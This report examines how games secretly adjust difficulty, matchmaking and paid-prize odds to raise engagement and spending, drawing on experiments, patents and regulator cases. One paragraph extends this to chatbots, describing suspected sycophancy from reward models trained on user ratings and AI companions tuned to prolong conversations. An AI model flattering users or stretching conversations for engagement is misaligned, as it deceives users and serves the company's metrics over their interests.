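# Hidden outcome manipulation in games and chatbots, and how regulators have handled it

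## What hidden outcome manipulation is and why users cannot see it

Hidden outcome manipulation means changing a user's chances or results without telling them, to affect how long they stay or how much they spend. The idea comes from video games, where software controls the difficulty of levels, the choice of opponents in online matches and the prizes in paid draws. The company running the software can quickly change any of these for everyone or for one person. The player sees only a lost match or a worthless prize, which could be bad luck.

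### What a game can change

Game designers have long adjusted difficulty to suit the player. Racing games, for instance, match the computer's cars to the player's skill. Changing a game's difficulty automatically in response to an individual player's behaviour is called dynamic difficulty adjustment, and it can be very hard to notice. Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, gave half of their 120 participants a shooting game with an altered clock. Every session lasted 90 seconds according to the on-screen clock, but the countdown ran slower for players who were scoring badly and faster for those who were scoring well, in steps too small to perceive.

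In games between people, a matchmaking system usually pairs players of similar skill. Engagement-optimised matchmaking instead chooses the pairings that make players least likely to quit. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a system and tested it in a simulation built on data from an Electronic Arts game.

Hidden manipulation can also affect the odds of paid prizes. A loot box is an item that players buy with money, directly or indirectly, and whose contents depend on chance; the Japanese form is called gacha. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) cites a count that found loot boxes in about 60% of the top-grossing games in the Apple and Google app stores by 2020. Odds that change with a player's purchases, results or other conditions are called dynamic probabilities. A secret cut in the odds differs from a secretly harder level because the player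 has paid for the draw and gets less for the money, which matters a good deal to regulators.

It is easy to overstate how much of this happens in games that people play. King, Delfabbro and colleagues, in *Unfair play?* (2019), examined 13 patents on in-game selling, twelve of which describe collecting data on players to tailor offers to them. A patent shows that a company wanted to own an idea, but not that it used the idea in a game. King and colleagues said that they were reviewing capabilities and that their selection did not represent games in general. Five years later, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *Banking in video games and virtual worlds*, described "dynamic odds" as an existing practice in which a player who is unlikely to spend gets better odds of earning rare items, which advertises those items to others, while a willing spender gets worse odds and higher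 prices. The footnote to that passage cites King and colleagues, so the evidence for it is patents.

A regulator's finding about a particular game is much stronger evidence. For example, KED Global's *Nexon fined over MapleStory in-game item selling* (2024) reported that South Korea fined Nexon for secretly lowering the odds of paid items in MapleStory. Players' own suspicions are weaker evidence than either, for reasons the experiments below show.

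### Why a company would bother

Players used to pay for a game once. The highest-earning games now make most of their revenue from microtransactions, which are small purchases made over the life of the game. Many of these games charge nothing upfront, a model called free-to-play. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission heard at a 2019 workshop that such purchases, including loot boxes, had become a multi-billion-dollar market that matters most to free games. The money usually comes from a fraction of the players, according to The Conversation's *Why freemium video games should embrace players who want to play for free*. Meta advises developers to increase installs, retention and monetisation.

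Retention is the share of users who are still active after a given time. Users churn when they leave, either for good or for a set period. Chen and colleagues count a player as churned after, for example, a week without a match, so a churned player may well come back. Churn risk is the predicted probability of churn, which a company can compute for each player from past results and habits.

To find out what changes these numbers, companies run A/B tests, in which they give two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare what the groups do. One of the first levels that the game studio King tested this way in its puzzle game Candy Crush Saga was level 65, which had been far too hard. mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a 'good' Candy Crush Saga level* reports that the studio's head of data science told a developers' conference that this level had earned more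 than any other and had also driven away the most players. Making it harder raised purchases in the short term, but making it easier kept people playing for longer, and some of those who stayed started paying at later levels. The studio now favours retention, and it can wait for players to start paying because many keep playing for a long time. Millions have passed level 10,000, most of them without paying anything.

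The company therefore had a reason to make the same level easier or harder, depending on whether it prioritized immediate sales or keeping players over the long term. Players may welcome hidden outcome manipulation, for example when a company secretly makes a level easier. This still meets the definition, because players cannot judge a change they don't know about, and the company made it for its own reasons.

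Purchases and return visits are examples of what the wider software industry calls engagement signals, which are measured user reactions, such as session length or a thumbs-up, that a company tunes a system to increase. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) collects experiments that suggest this tuning works. In these experiments, social media platforms kept some users on a roughly chronological feed while everyone else got a feed ranked largely by predicted engagement. The users on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay, and the gap lasted for months or years. The normal rankings also used factors other than predicted engagement, so those factors may explain some of the gap.

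### Adapting in the open

Adaptation is not objectionable in itself. A game that offers an easy mode after five failures adapts to the player, and the player knows it. Players also know about the adaptation in a published pity system, a rule that raises the odds of a prize, or guarantees it, after a number of failed draws. *Gacha Game* (2022) traces the rule to the Japanese game Granblue Fantasy in 2016 and gives an example in which each box costs $2 and has a 0.6% chance of holding the wanted item. With the pity system, buyers pay $125 on average, the same as they would at a flat 1.6% without it. Odds that jump from under 1% to certainty change far more than odds that somebody has halved, but a buyer who can read the rule can work out the most that the item could cost and can decide to walk away.

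Some arrangements are neither fully disclosed nor fully hidden. Many games' terms of use allow the company to change the price, availability or value of virtual goods at any time, and King and colleagues describe terms that let undisclosed factors determine the price. A company could argue that these terms inform its players. This argument seems weak, because a player who knows that anything may change still does not know when the odds have fallen. Probability disclosure, a duty to publish the chance of each random result, is more specific, but even published figures can leave a lot out. The shooter Apex Legends publishes a 24.8% chance of at least one item of "epic" rank or better, which includes the 7.4% chance of a "legendary" one. Outside China, Counter-Strike shows players only how rare each category is supposed to be.

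Hidden outcome manipulation also differs from a dark pattern, an interface design that deceives or pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make. One example of a dark pattern is a countdown timer on an offer that never expires. Users can see the timer, take a screenshot and complain, whereas changing a probability doesn't alter what is on the screen.

One argument for hiding difficulty adjustment is that players who know the game is helping them will enjoy it less. Denisova and Cairns tested this with an adaptive timer. They told a third of the participants nothing about it, a third that it existed, and a third exactly how it worked. Only half the players in each group actually had it. Fully informed players scored higher on a standard immersion questionnaire than uninformed ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and knowing about the timer did not reduce the benefit of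 the adaptation. This suggests that secrecy about difficulty adjustment is less necessary than designers have assumed. However, the study used short sessions of a single-player game with no money at stake, so it doesn't show whether people would keep buying loot boxes after learning that their odds had dropped, though presumably fewer would.

### Why players cannot tell

People are bad at sensing whether a game is adapting to them. For *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), Denisova and Cairns had 21 people play two sessions of the survival game Don't Starve and told them that in one session an adaptive AI would fit the world to their skill. There was no such AI, and both worlds were random. Participants still described what it had done. Some thought it had left supplies where they needed them, and others thought it had sent more monsters because they were doing well. Eleven found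 the "adaptive" session harder and ten found it easier. All of them were surprised to learn the truth. Together with the experiment in which players didn't notice the clock speeding up and slowing down, this shows that players can both imagine adjustments and miss real ones. The presence or absence of complaints on a game's forum is therefore poor evidence of whether the game is rigged.

Counting prizes works better than intuition, but even 100 draws can reveal little. Suppose that a hypothetical game advertises a prize at 1% per draw, but the company has set it at 0.5%. A player makes 100 draws and wins nothing. The chance of this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, if the advertised rate is true, and 0.995^100, or about 61%, if the rate is 0.5%. A player who initially thought there was a 10% chance of cheating should now put it at a bit over 15%.

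A proper test would need to accuse an honest game at most 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and catch this particular dishonest one 80% of the time (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of draws is

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.005 × 0.995)) / (0.01 − 0.005)]² ≈ 1,990.

A player would need about 2,000 draws to test whether a prize advertised at 1% odds really has odds of 0.5%. The advertised odds should yield about 20 prizes and the real ones about 10. A player who won 12 or fewer could reasonably allege manipulation, but this test would miss the fraud one time in five. At 2,000 won a draw, roughly the price KED Global gives for a draw in MapleStory, the test costs 4 million won, or about $3,000.

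Players can get a larger sample by pooling their results. Twenty players with 100 draws each have 2,000 between them. But they have to report their dull results as faithfully as their exciting ones, and mostly the exciting ones circulate online. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* notes that content creators publish highlight reels containing only their most impressive wins. The players must also face the same odds. If the company halves the odds for only half of them, the pooled rate is 0.75%, the same test needs nearly 9,000 draws, and a positive result still does not identify who was cheated. King and colleagues make this point about the patented systems in general. Players can beat a fixed challenge, such as a difficult boss, by comparing notes, but once a game treats each of them differently, they can no longer combine their observations to learn how the whole system works.

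The company, by contrast, has a record of every draw by every player and knows the odds because it set them. The longer people play, the better it can predict what they will do. King and colleagues call this an information asymmetry and expect it to widen with time.

### From prizes to replies

The player in the example is in a bad position but has one large advantage, which is that the company advertised a probability of 1%. A player willing to spend 4 million won on 2,000 draws could check that figure, and so could a regulator with access to the company's records. Without an advertised probability, the player would have no claim to compare the 2,000 results against.

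A chatbot writes each reply anew for one person. Developers train it partly on scores from a reward model, which is itself trained to predict which replies will be rated well. The ratings can come from users, in which case they are engagement signals. One suspected result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The stakes are probably highest with AI companions, chatbots that people use, or that companies design, for an ongoing personal relationship, because the company is selling the length of that relationship. No developer publishes the probability that a reply will flatter the user or prolong a conversation the user was about to end. Users can't easily detect such manipulation by comparing conversations either, because those differ for many innocent reasons.

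## Difficulty that adjusts to the risk of a player quitting

Early research on dynamic difficulty adjustment aimed to help struggling players. Around 2004, Hunicke and Chapman's *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* described Hamlet, a system they were building into the engine of the shooter Half-Life. Hamlet tracks the damage a player takes and estimates the probability that it will soon exceed the player's remaining health. If a player is repeatedly at risk of dying, which Hunicke and Chapman call "flailing", Hamlet can place a health pack nearby, make enemies less accurate or weaken later ones. The aim was to keep players in flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for absorption in a task that is neither too hard nor too easy. Hunicke and Chapman planned to monitor players' heart rates, and would consider the system a success if it kept players alive longer without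 making the game less exciting.

They also wanted the adjustments to be as seamless as possible. They noted that changing enemies who have not yet appeared is less likely to spoil the illusion than changing ones who are already shooting. So hiding the adjustments was part of the design even when the purpose was to make the game better.

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) proposed adjusting difficulty for a different purpose, to maximise the number of rounds a player plays before quitting or finishing the game. The researchers worked at Electronic Arts, which players later sued over suspected difficulty adjustment in its sports games. They objected that existing systems react to whatever is frustrating the player at the moment, and cannot tell how much easier the game should get for the best long-term result. Their own calculation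 does not include whether the player is having fun. It uses rounds, which are easy to count and closely track other engagement signals such as playing time. Maximising rounds also stops the system from making the game so easy that players rush to the end.

### Choosing the win rate that keeps people playing

The method treats a game as a graph in which each point is an attempt at a level, such as the third attempt at level 40. From there a player can win and move on to the first attempt at level 41, lose and try again, or quit. Xue and colleagues estimated the chance of quitting at each point from past players' records, counting anyone who didn't play for seven days as having quit. This chance depends only on the level, the attempt and whether the player has just won or lost. The system therefore gives everyone on the third attempt at level 40 the same target win rate, and doesn't predict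 whether a particular person will quit.

Let R(k,t) be the expected number of rounds that a player on attempt t at level k has still to play, including the current one. Let w be the chance of winning this round, c_W the chance of quitting after a win and c_L the chance of quitting after a loss. Then

R(k,t) = 1 + w × (1 − c_W) × R(k+1,1) + (1 − w) × (1 − c_L) × R(k,t+1)

The 1 is the current round. The next term covers players who win and stay, and the last term covers players who lose and stay. (The published equation has R(k+1,t) in place of R(k+1,1). This is apparently a slip, since Xue and colleagues say that a winner starts the next level at the first attempt.)

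The method takes the churn rates as given and chooses w within the limits each level allows. It finds the best values by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the game. Finishing the last level has a value of zero because there is nothing left to play, and the calculation stops at 30 attempts per level. Since R(k,t) is linear in w, the best w is always at one of the limits. The easiest setting is best when (1 − c_W) × R(k+1,1) is larger than (1 − c_L) × R(k,t+1), and the hardest setting is best when it is smaller.

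Take an invented game with two levels, where the company can set the win rate anywhere from 20% to 80%. Suppose that 5% of players quit after a win, 10% quit after losing their first attempt at a level and 50% quit after losing their second. A third attempt counts as one round, and the calculation stops there. Working backwards gives:

| Point in the game | Further rounds after a win | Further rounds after a loss | Best win rate | Expected rounds, R |
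| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2, attempt 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 20% | 1.40 |
| Level 2, attempt 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1.40 = 1.26 | 20% | 2.01 |
| Level 1, attempt 2 | 0.95 × 2.01 = 1.91 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 80% | 2.63 |
| Level 1, attempt 1 | 0.95 × 2.01 = 1.91 | 0.9 × 2.63 = 2.36 | 20% | 3.27 |

Level 2 is as hard as possible because a player who wins it has finished the game. On level 1, the best plan is to make the player likely to lose once, while few players quit after a loss, and then likely to win before the risk of quitting after a loss reaches 50%. Under this plan, a player can expect to play 3.27 rounds, compared with 2.64 at a constant win rate of 50% and 2.27 if every round is as easy as possible.

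The example exaggerates how often making a player lose is worthwhile, because the game is so short. With an endless supply of such levels, the same churn rates would make the easy setting the best choice every time. But the method has no built-in bias towards helping the player, and it makes a level harder whenever the churn rates make that the better choice.

Electronic Arts used the method in a mobile match-three game, a type of puzzle in which players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three or more of the same colour. The game had more than 200 levels, and each round began from one of 100 starting layouts. Some layouts were much easier than others. On one level, players won 75% of rounds from the easiest layout and 15% from the hardest. At the start of each round, the game contacted a server, which looked up the optimal win rate for that level and attempt and picked at random from the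 five most suitable layouts.

Xue and colleagues chose to change the layouts partly because players could not see the change. They wrote that players would notice if the level's goal got easier on a second attempt, and would feel less accomplishment when they won.

They tested the system on the live game. A control group got random layouts, as all players had before, and the other group got layouts chosen by the system. The share of players in the adjusted group rose from 10% to 40% and then 70% over about six months. That group played between 4.4% and 7.9% more rounds than the control group, depending on the phase of the test and the type of phone, and spent between 4.4% and 9.0% more time playing. The smallest gains came in the first month, when the churn estimates were based on little data.

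Revenue from purchases did not differ significantly between the groups. Xue and colleagues suggest that the players the system kept were unlikely to spend anyway. They don't report how often the system chose a harder layout than chance would have given, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the extra play came from helping players and how much from holding them back.

### Easier boards for players who were drifting away

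Another trial tested only changes that helped players and found that they made money. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analysed an experiment that an unnamed company had run on a free match-three game similar to Candy Crush Saga. The study followed about 330,000 players over 12 weeks, and the experiment ran from 11 June to 3 August.

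The game slows players down in several ways. They start with five lives, lose one each time they fail and get one back every 30 minutes. After level 40, and every 20 levels after that, they reach a "gate", where they must wait five days or pay the equivalent of about $1. They can also buy "extras" that make a board easier. They pay for all of these with coins. Everyone gets 70 coins free and can buy more.

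The company enrolled players who had passed level 20 and had then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week, which it took as a sign that they might quit. It randomly assigned about 42% of them to receive easier boards. Each midnight it counted the rounds each of them had played in the previous seven days and set the next day's difficulty accordingly. For a player just under the 20-round limit, it raised by 20% the chance that neighbouring pieces would share a colour, and by 10% the chance of getting special pieces that clear several others at once. For someone who had played five rounds or fewer, the increases were as large as 100% and 45%. The goals of the levels stayed the same for everyone, so these players would have seen only luckier boards. Ascarza and colleagues call this a "behind the scenes" adjustment and do not mention telling players about it.

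The cleanest comparison is on each player's first day in the experiment, before the easier boards could affect how much help the player got next:

| Outcome | Normal boards | Easier boards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played that day | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| New levels passed that day | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
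| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Rounds in which the player used an extra | 2.29% | 2.04% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase that day, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Easier boards had a modest effect on retention, with about 27 more players in every thousand coming back the next day. Over 30 days, players with easier boards played on one more day and for ten more rounds on average, a rise in engagement of roughly 20% according to Ascarza and colleagues.

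The company had expected people to spend more when the game was harder. Players with easier boards were indeed less likely to use extras or coins in any given round, but they played more rounds and so had more chances to buy something. Their total spending was higher from the first day. Ascarza and colleagues also found that these players were more likely to pay when they reached a gate, and suggest that recent progress made them more eager to continue.

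I would put less weight on that last finding than on the rest.

*Personalized Game Design for Improved User Retention and Monetization in Freemium Games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2023), an earlier working paper on the same trial, repeated the analysis with controls for each player's past behaviour, and the effect at gates disappeared. The rise in total spending does not depend on that effect, because it comes from comparing the two whole randomly assigned groups.

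The revenue gain was roughly seven or eight cents per player over 30 days. Ascarza and colleagues had to estimate it from typical prices for purchases and advertisements because the company disguised its revenue. About four-fifths of the gain came from purchases and the rest from advertising. Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, misreported these shares in its summary of the research as increases of 79% in purchase revenue and 21% in advertising revenue.

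The help in the trial was temporary, and a player who returned and played 20 rounds in a week went back to normal boards the next day. Ascarza and colleagues don't know how people behave once the normal difficulty returns, or whether easy boards leave them less skilled at the game.

### What King did after level 65

King's experience with Candy Crush Saga also suggests that hard levels cost more revenue than they earn. Level 65 earned the most revenue but also lost the most players, according to mobilegamer.biz, which reports that the level was so hard because King had originally meant it to be the last. After testing that level, King looked for bad levels throughout the game.

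This is harder than it sounds, because people quit difficult levels even when they enjoy them. King's answer was to measure difficulty and engagement separately, using a model that Reguera, Colomer-de-Simón and colleagues (2019), in *The Physics of Fun*, fitted to the records of 11.8 million Candy Crush players. "Time to pass" is the average number of attempts that players would need if nobody ever gave up. "Time to abandon" is the average number they would make before giving up if the level were secretly impossible. If a is the average number of attempts among players who passed, and p is the share of players who quit at that level, then

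time to pass = a / (1 − p)  and  time to abandon = a / p

Suppose two levels each lose 20% of their players, but those who pass need ten attempts on one level and two on the other. The harder level has a time to pass of 12.5 attempts and a time to abandon of 50, compared with 2.5 and 10 for the easier level. The levels look equally bad if judged by churn alone, but players will put up with five times as many attempts at the harder one.

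King used measures like these to find and fix its 100 least fun levels, and told developers that engagement rose significantly, though the published account gives no figures. King changed the levels themselves rather than secretly adjusting them for individual players, so outside a test, people stuck on the same level could still compare their experiences. King's record is therefore evidence of how difficulty affects revenue, not an example of dynamic difficulty adjustment.

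### Watching for the moment when interest fades

More recent research tries to detect the risk of quitting while a person is playing. *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Mi and Gao, 2025) proposes software that measures how long someone plays in each unit of time. If playing time keeps falling during one challenge, the software treats this as a sign that the challenge is too hard and eases it. If playing time keeps falling from one challenge to the next, the software treats this as a sign of boredom and makes the game harder.

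Mi and Gao built seven small games of different genres and had 100 volunteers play every game with and without the system over six weeks. Average playing time rose from 181 to 237 minutes, and the average score on an engagement questionnaire rose from 16.4 to 21.2. The questionnaire is useful because neither the Electronic Arts trial nor the one that Ascarza and colleagues analysed included a survey of players. But the volunteers had agreed to play each version of each game for two days, so the study measured how long they played, not whether they would have quit for good.

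Mi and Gao also recommend against directly changing a player's visible attributes, because this would "break the concealment of DDA" (dynamic difficulty adjustment) and make the experience worse. Designers can instead adjust opponents and teammates, or slightly raise the player's hidden chance of landing a hit.

### Would players mind?

Netzer calls easier boards a "win-win strategy", and there is a good case for this. Players in the trial won more often and needed fewer extras per round. In effect, the company gave away some of the help it normally sells. Those who spent money chose to, at prices they could see, and nobody faced a board harder than normal. Few people would call it manipulation if a café gave its less regular customers a larger slice of cake to bring them back.

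One weakness in this defence is that people can play more without enjoying the game more. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) distinguishes objective difficulty, the probability of failing a task, from subjective difficulty, which only players can report, and notes that very few studies have examined how the two are related. The company in the trial could not tell whether the players who came back were glad they had.

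The company's reason for helping also affects who gets help. Ascarza and colleagues looked for the players most affected by easier boards. Players who had already spent money in the game brought in more than twice as much extra revenue as the average player. Frustrated players, who had failed their current level many times, played more but brought in the least extra revenue. A company would therefore help the frustrated players first if it wanted players to have fun and the spenders first if it wanted revenue, and neither group could tell which policy it was under.

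The concealment objection is stronger against the Electronic Arts method, which can choose a harder board because people who lose at that point rarely quit. A player who loses on such a board and then buys help has paid to get past an obstacle the company deliberately put there. The trial found no increase in revenue, so there is no evidence that Electronic Arts profited in this way. But players could not tell whether the company was helping or hindering them, and they would presumably feel differently about the two.

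Even a helpful adjustment can have a downside. Denisova and Cairns warn in *Adaptation in Digital Games* that players may get a "watered down" experience instead of a real challenge. Someone who finally beats level 60 may think they have improved, when in fact the game gave them a luckier board. Xue and colleagues hid the adjustment because they thought players would value their wins less if they noticed it. If that is right, part of the benefit depends on players believing something false. Players may not notice the adjustment on their own. Participants in *From Frustration to Fun* (2025), a study of an adaptive puzzle game, did not feel that the adaptive system had made a difference.

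However, Denisova and Cairns's experiment with the adaptive timer counts against the idea that openness spoils the game. A company might also keep the rule secret because players could exploit it. Anyone who knew that boards got easier after a week of little play could stop playing for a few days whenever a level became annoying. That would defeat the purpose of a system meant to keep people playing. A company could avoid this by telling players that it sometimes makes the boards easier, but not exactly when.

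Neither company's trial included a third group that played adjusted boards and saw a notice saying so. Such a group would have shown how much of the extra play depended on secrecy.

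## Opponents chosen to keep players in the game

A company can make a puzzle board easier for one player without hurting anyone else. In a match between two people, though, one player's win is the other's loss, so a company that wants to keep both has to judge which one is less likely to quit after losing.

The usual method of pairing people by skill avoids this decision, but it rests on the assumption that players like close games best. Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Electronic Arts, checked the assumption against data from one of the company's popular games. They found that the risk of quitting varied a lot with a player's last three results:

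| Last three results, most recent last | Share who then stopped playing for 7 days |
| --- | --- |
| Draw-loss-win, loss-loss-win, loss-draw-win or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win-win-win | 3.7% |
| Draw-loss-loss, loss-win-loss or loss-draw-loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win-win-loss | 4.9% |
| Loss-loss-loss | 5.1% |

Players who win after two losses are about half as likely to quit as players who lose a third time. The difference is smaller after two wins. These figures come from ordinary play, not an experiment, and players who have lost three times in a row may be tired or new to the game as well as discouraged. The method nevertheless attributes the whole difference to the match results.

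### From predictions to pairings

The system first estimates the chance of each result from the two players' skill ratings, much as chess ratings predict who will win. For each possible result, it then predicts each player's churn risk, given their recent record with that result added. The combined risk for a pair is

risk(i, j) = Σ P(result) × [churn risk of i after that result + churn risk of j after that result]

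where the sum runs over win, loss and draw. The opponent matters only through the result, so a narrow defeat in the coming match counts the same as a humiliating one.

The system then represents each waiting player as a point on a graph and labels the line between every two players with their combined risk. It looks for the set of lines that pairs each player with exactly one opponent and has the lowest total risk. Mathematicians call this problem minimum weight perfect matching. There are about 3 × 10^78 ways to pair up 100 players, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

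Suppose that four players are waiting. Ana and Ben are strong but have each lost their last two matches, while Cara and Dan are weaker and have each won their last two. A strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time, equals win half the time, and nobody draws. Using the rates in the table, with 2.6% for a win after two losses, the combined risks are:

- Ana against Ben: 2.6 + 5.1 = 7.7%
- Cara against Dan: 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6%
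- either strong player against either weak one: 0.8 × (2.6 + 4.9) + 0.2 × (5.1 + 3.7) = 7.76%

The fairest pairing puts Ana against Ben and Cara against Dan, but mixing them loses fewer players:

| | Even matches | Mixed matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's and Ben's chance of winning | 50% | 80% |
| Churn risk for each of them | 3.85% | 3.10% |
| Cara's and Dan's chance of winning | 50% | 20% |
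| Churn risk for each of them | 4.30% | 4.66% |
| Total churn risk | 16.3% | 15.5% |

The system can't create extra wins, so it gives the available ones to the players who are most likely to leave without one. As a result, Cara and Dan will probably lose, and they become slightly more likely to quit. If the strong players were on winning streaks and the weak ones on losing streaks instead, mixing would raise the total to 17.1% and the system would choose even matches.

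### Small gains in a simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, using records of 36.9 million one-on-one matches that 1.68 million people played in the first half of 2016. In each round, they drew a pool of 100 to 500 players with realistic skills and histories, paired them, and used their models to decide who won and who quit. Quitting meant not playing another one-on-one match for eight hours. They ran 10,000 rounds for each pool size.

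With 500 players waiting, an average of 261.2 stayed under engagement-optimised matchmaking, compared with 259.2 under skill-based matchmaking and 259.7 under random pairing. In the pools of 200 or more, engagement-optimised matchmaking retained 0.3% to 0.9% more players than skill-based matchmaking.

In pools of 100, however, skill-based matchmaking kept more players than their system did, 52.5 against 51.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance has more influence in small pools. But the difference was statistically significant by their own test, and their system minimised the same risk that determined who quit in the simulation, so on average it should never have done worse. This is a reason to be careful with the small gains in the other pools too.

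They also calculated that an average gain of 0.7% per round would leave 15% more players after 20 rounds, because 1.007^20 ≈ 1.15. The simulation did not follow the same players for 20 rounds. Only about half of them stayed after any one match, so few would reach 20 rounds.

Chen and colleagues note that a company could use the same method to optimise playing time "or even spending" instead of churn. The lines on the graph would then represent predicted purchases, and the system would choose the opponents predicted to make people buy the most.

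### Giving the loss to someone who can take it

The 2017 method accounts only for the next match. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Chen (a different Chen), Elmachtoub and Lei, works out the best policy over the long run. In its simplest model, players have one of two skill levels, a high-skilled player always beats a low-skilled one, and players quit for good after two losses in a row.

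If players face only opponents of equal skill, each has an even chance of winning. On average, a player who has just won will then play six more matches, including the last one, and a player who has just lost will play four. A high-skilled player who has just lost and a low-skilled player who has just won can therefore expect to play ten more matches in total. If the company instead matches them against each other once before returning to even matches, the high-skilled player wins and can expect to play 1 + 6 = 7 matches, while the low-skilled player loses and can expect to play 1 + 4 = 5. The total rises to twelve because the loss goes to the player who has just won, who can take it without quitting.

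A 2022 conference abstract of the same title describes the main part of the optimal policy. The policy matches high-skilled players who are one loss from quitting with as many low-skilled players as possible who are not about to quit. When there are too many low-skilled players, it also matches some high-skilled players with low-skilled ones who are one loss from quitting. In the simple model, those low-skilled players are certain to lose and leave, so a policy that maximises total engagement can include matches known in advance to make some players quit.

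Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also consider two unpopular ways of raising engagement, pay-to-win and bots. Pay-to-win lets players buy an advantage. The researchers find that it can increase total play when most players are low-skilled, because it changes the mix of skill levels, and that even low-skilled players who don't pay are sometimes better off. The model measures engagement, so "better off" doesn't mean that players think they lost fairly. Bots are computer-controlled opponents that can lose any number of times without quitting. Better matchmaking reduces the number of bots a company needs.

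To estimate the gains in practice, the researchers fitted a more general version of the model to matches from the chess site Lichess. INFORMS, which publishes the journal, puts the number of matches at 5.4 million in *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). The optimal policy increased engagement by 4% to 6% over skill-based matchmaking. In the journal version, the researchers estimate that the site could instead use 3% fewer bots, down from 15% in the 2022 abstract. INFORMS also mentions gains of up to 50%, but only under certain theoretical conditions.

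The 4% to 6% gain is a calculation of what Lichess players would have done, and it depends on the model of why they quit. It changed fairly little when Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei tried three other starting populations, ranging from 3.2% to 6.9%. They also proved that the total benefit in their model is finite, so it cannot keep compounding as the 15% extrapolation assumes.

Data from a live game gives some support to the idea that fair matches are not the best for retention. *Match experiences affect interest* analysed 42 days of server logs and found that weaker opponents reduced churn more than equal ones. Winning several matches in a row could increase churn, which suggests that players can also get bored of winning.

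### Matching players with what they might buy

In October 2017 Activision, the publisher of the shooter series Call of Duty, received a patent on using matchmaking to sell items. RPX's *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games* reproduces the claims. The system identifies an item that a player doesn't own but may want, based on the player's profile or the item's usefulness in a particular level. It then puts the player in a match with someone who has the item, and afterwards records whether the player bought it.

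In an example from the patent's summary, a junior player is matched with an expert and may wish to emulate the expert by getting the same weapon. A junior player facing an expert will usually lose, and may blame the weapon. Such matching would be hidden outcome manipulation if the company didn't disclose it, though the patent's claims don't require an uneven match, only that the other player owns the item.

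In *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017), an Activision spokesperson said that a research team working separately from the game studios had filed the patent in 2015, and that it "has not been implemented in-game". GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions* also noted that the patent did not indicate whether any Activision game used the system. This report found no evidence contradicting the company's denial.

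Electronic Arts has patents closer to the 2017 paper. One, by Xue, Zaman and colleagues, including several of the paper's authors, covers choosing between matchmaking plans based on predicted churn or retention. Another, summarised in Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 10,610,786*, lists predicted retention among many possible criteria, alongside skill, location and waiting time. Neither the patents nor the simulation is evidence that Electronic Arts chose opponents this way in a released game.

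### What companies have tried on real players

NetEase, a Chinese games company, has tested this kind of matchmaking in live games. In *EnMatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a system that predicts whether each player will start another match within 30 minutes, then forms the teams with the highest total across these predictions. They compared it with other systems for two weeks in two games, a basketball game with teams of three and an online role-playing game with battles of 15 against 15.

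Two of the older algorithms were tested in two versions, one designed for fairness and one for engagement. With the same share of traffic, the engagement versions produced 8.5% to 10.8% more matches than the fair ones. EnMatch produced 13% to 17% more than the fair versions. Wang and colleagues report these totals without margins of error, and don't mention telling players about the test or say whether NetEase kept the system afterward.

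Rigging who won may not explain all of this extra play. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that winning teams of one strong player and two weaker ones sent 19% more chat messages and gave each other 16% more upvotes than winning teams of equals. Quitting also varied by role. After three straight losses, 8.4% of those who had played the main role each time quit, compared with 6.2% of those who had played in support. Some people may prefer a less even match with a better team.

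Activision has published more about its matchmaking tests than most companies, and the results suggest that fairer matches help retain most players. In early 2024, it loosened the limits on skill differences for half of the North American players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) reports the results after a month. Among the least skilled 90% of players, fewer returned within 14 days than in the control group, while more of the top 10% did. Players across 80% of the skill range were more likely to quit mid-match, and one-sided matches became more common for everyone.

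When Activision tightened the limits instead, 90% of players quit fewer matches, but the best players had a worse experience. Activision didn't adopt the change.

These results are compatible with the case for engagement-optimised matchmaking. Activision compared tighter and looser skill limits but did not test choosing opponents by each player's churn risk. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei likewise found that random pairing on Lichess would do worse than skill-based matchmaking, but that a more sophisticated system would do better than both.

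Call of Duty's *An Inside Look at Matchmaking* (2024) states that neither the time nor the money people spend on the game affects whom they play. That may well be true of each match, but Activision used return rates to decide how much skill should count in matchmaking. Engagement data can therefore shape matchmaking without the system estimating how likely a particular player is to quit.

The company does not tell players when it runs such tests, because knowing might change how they behave or what feedback they give. This is a normal reason for secrecy in an experiment, but it also means that for a month, millions of matches may have been more lopsided than usual and nobody playing them could know why. PC Gamer reported the test as a secret experiment on players.

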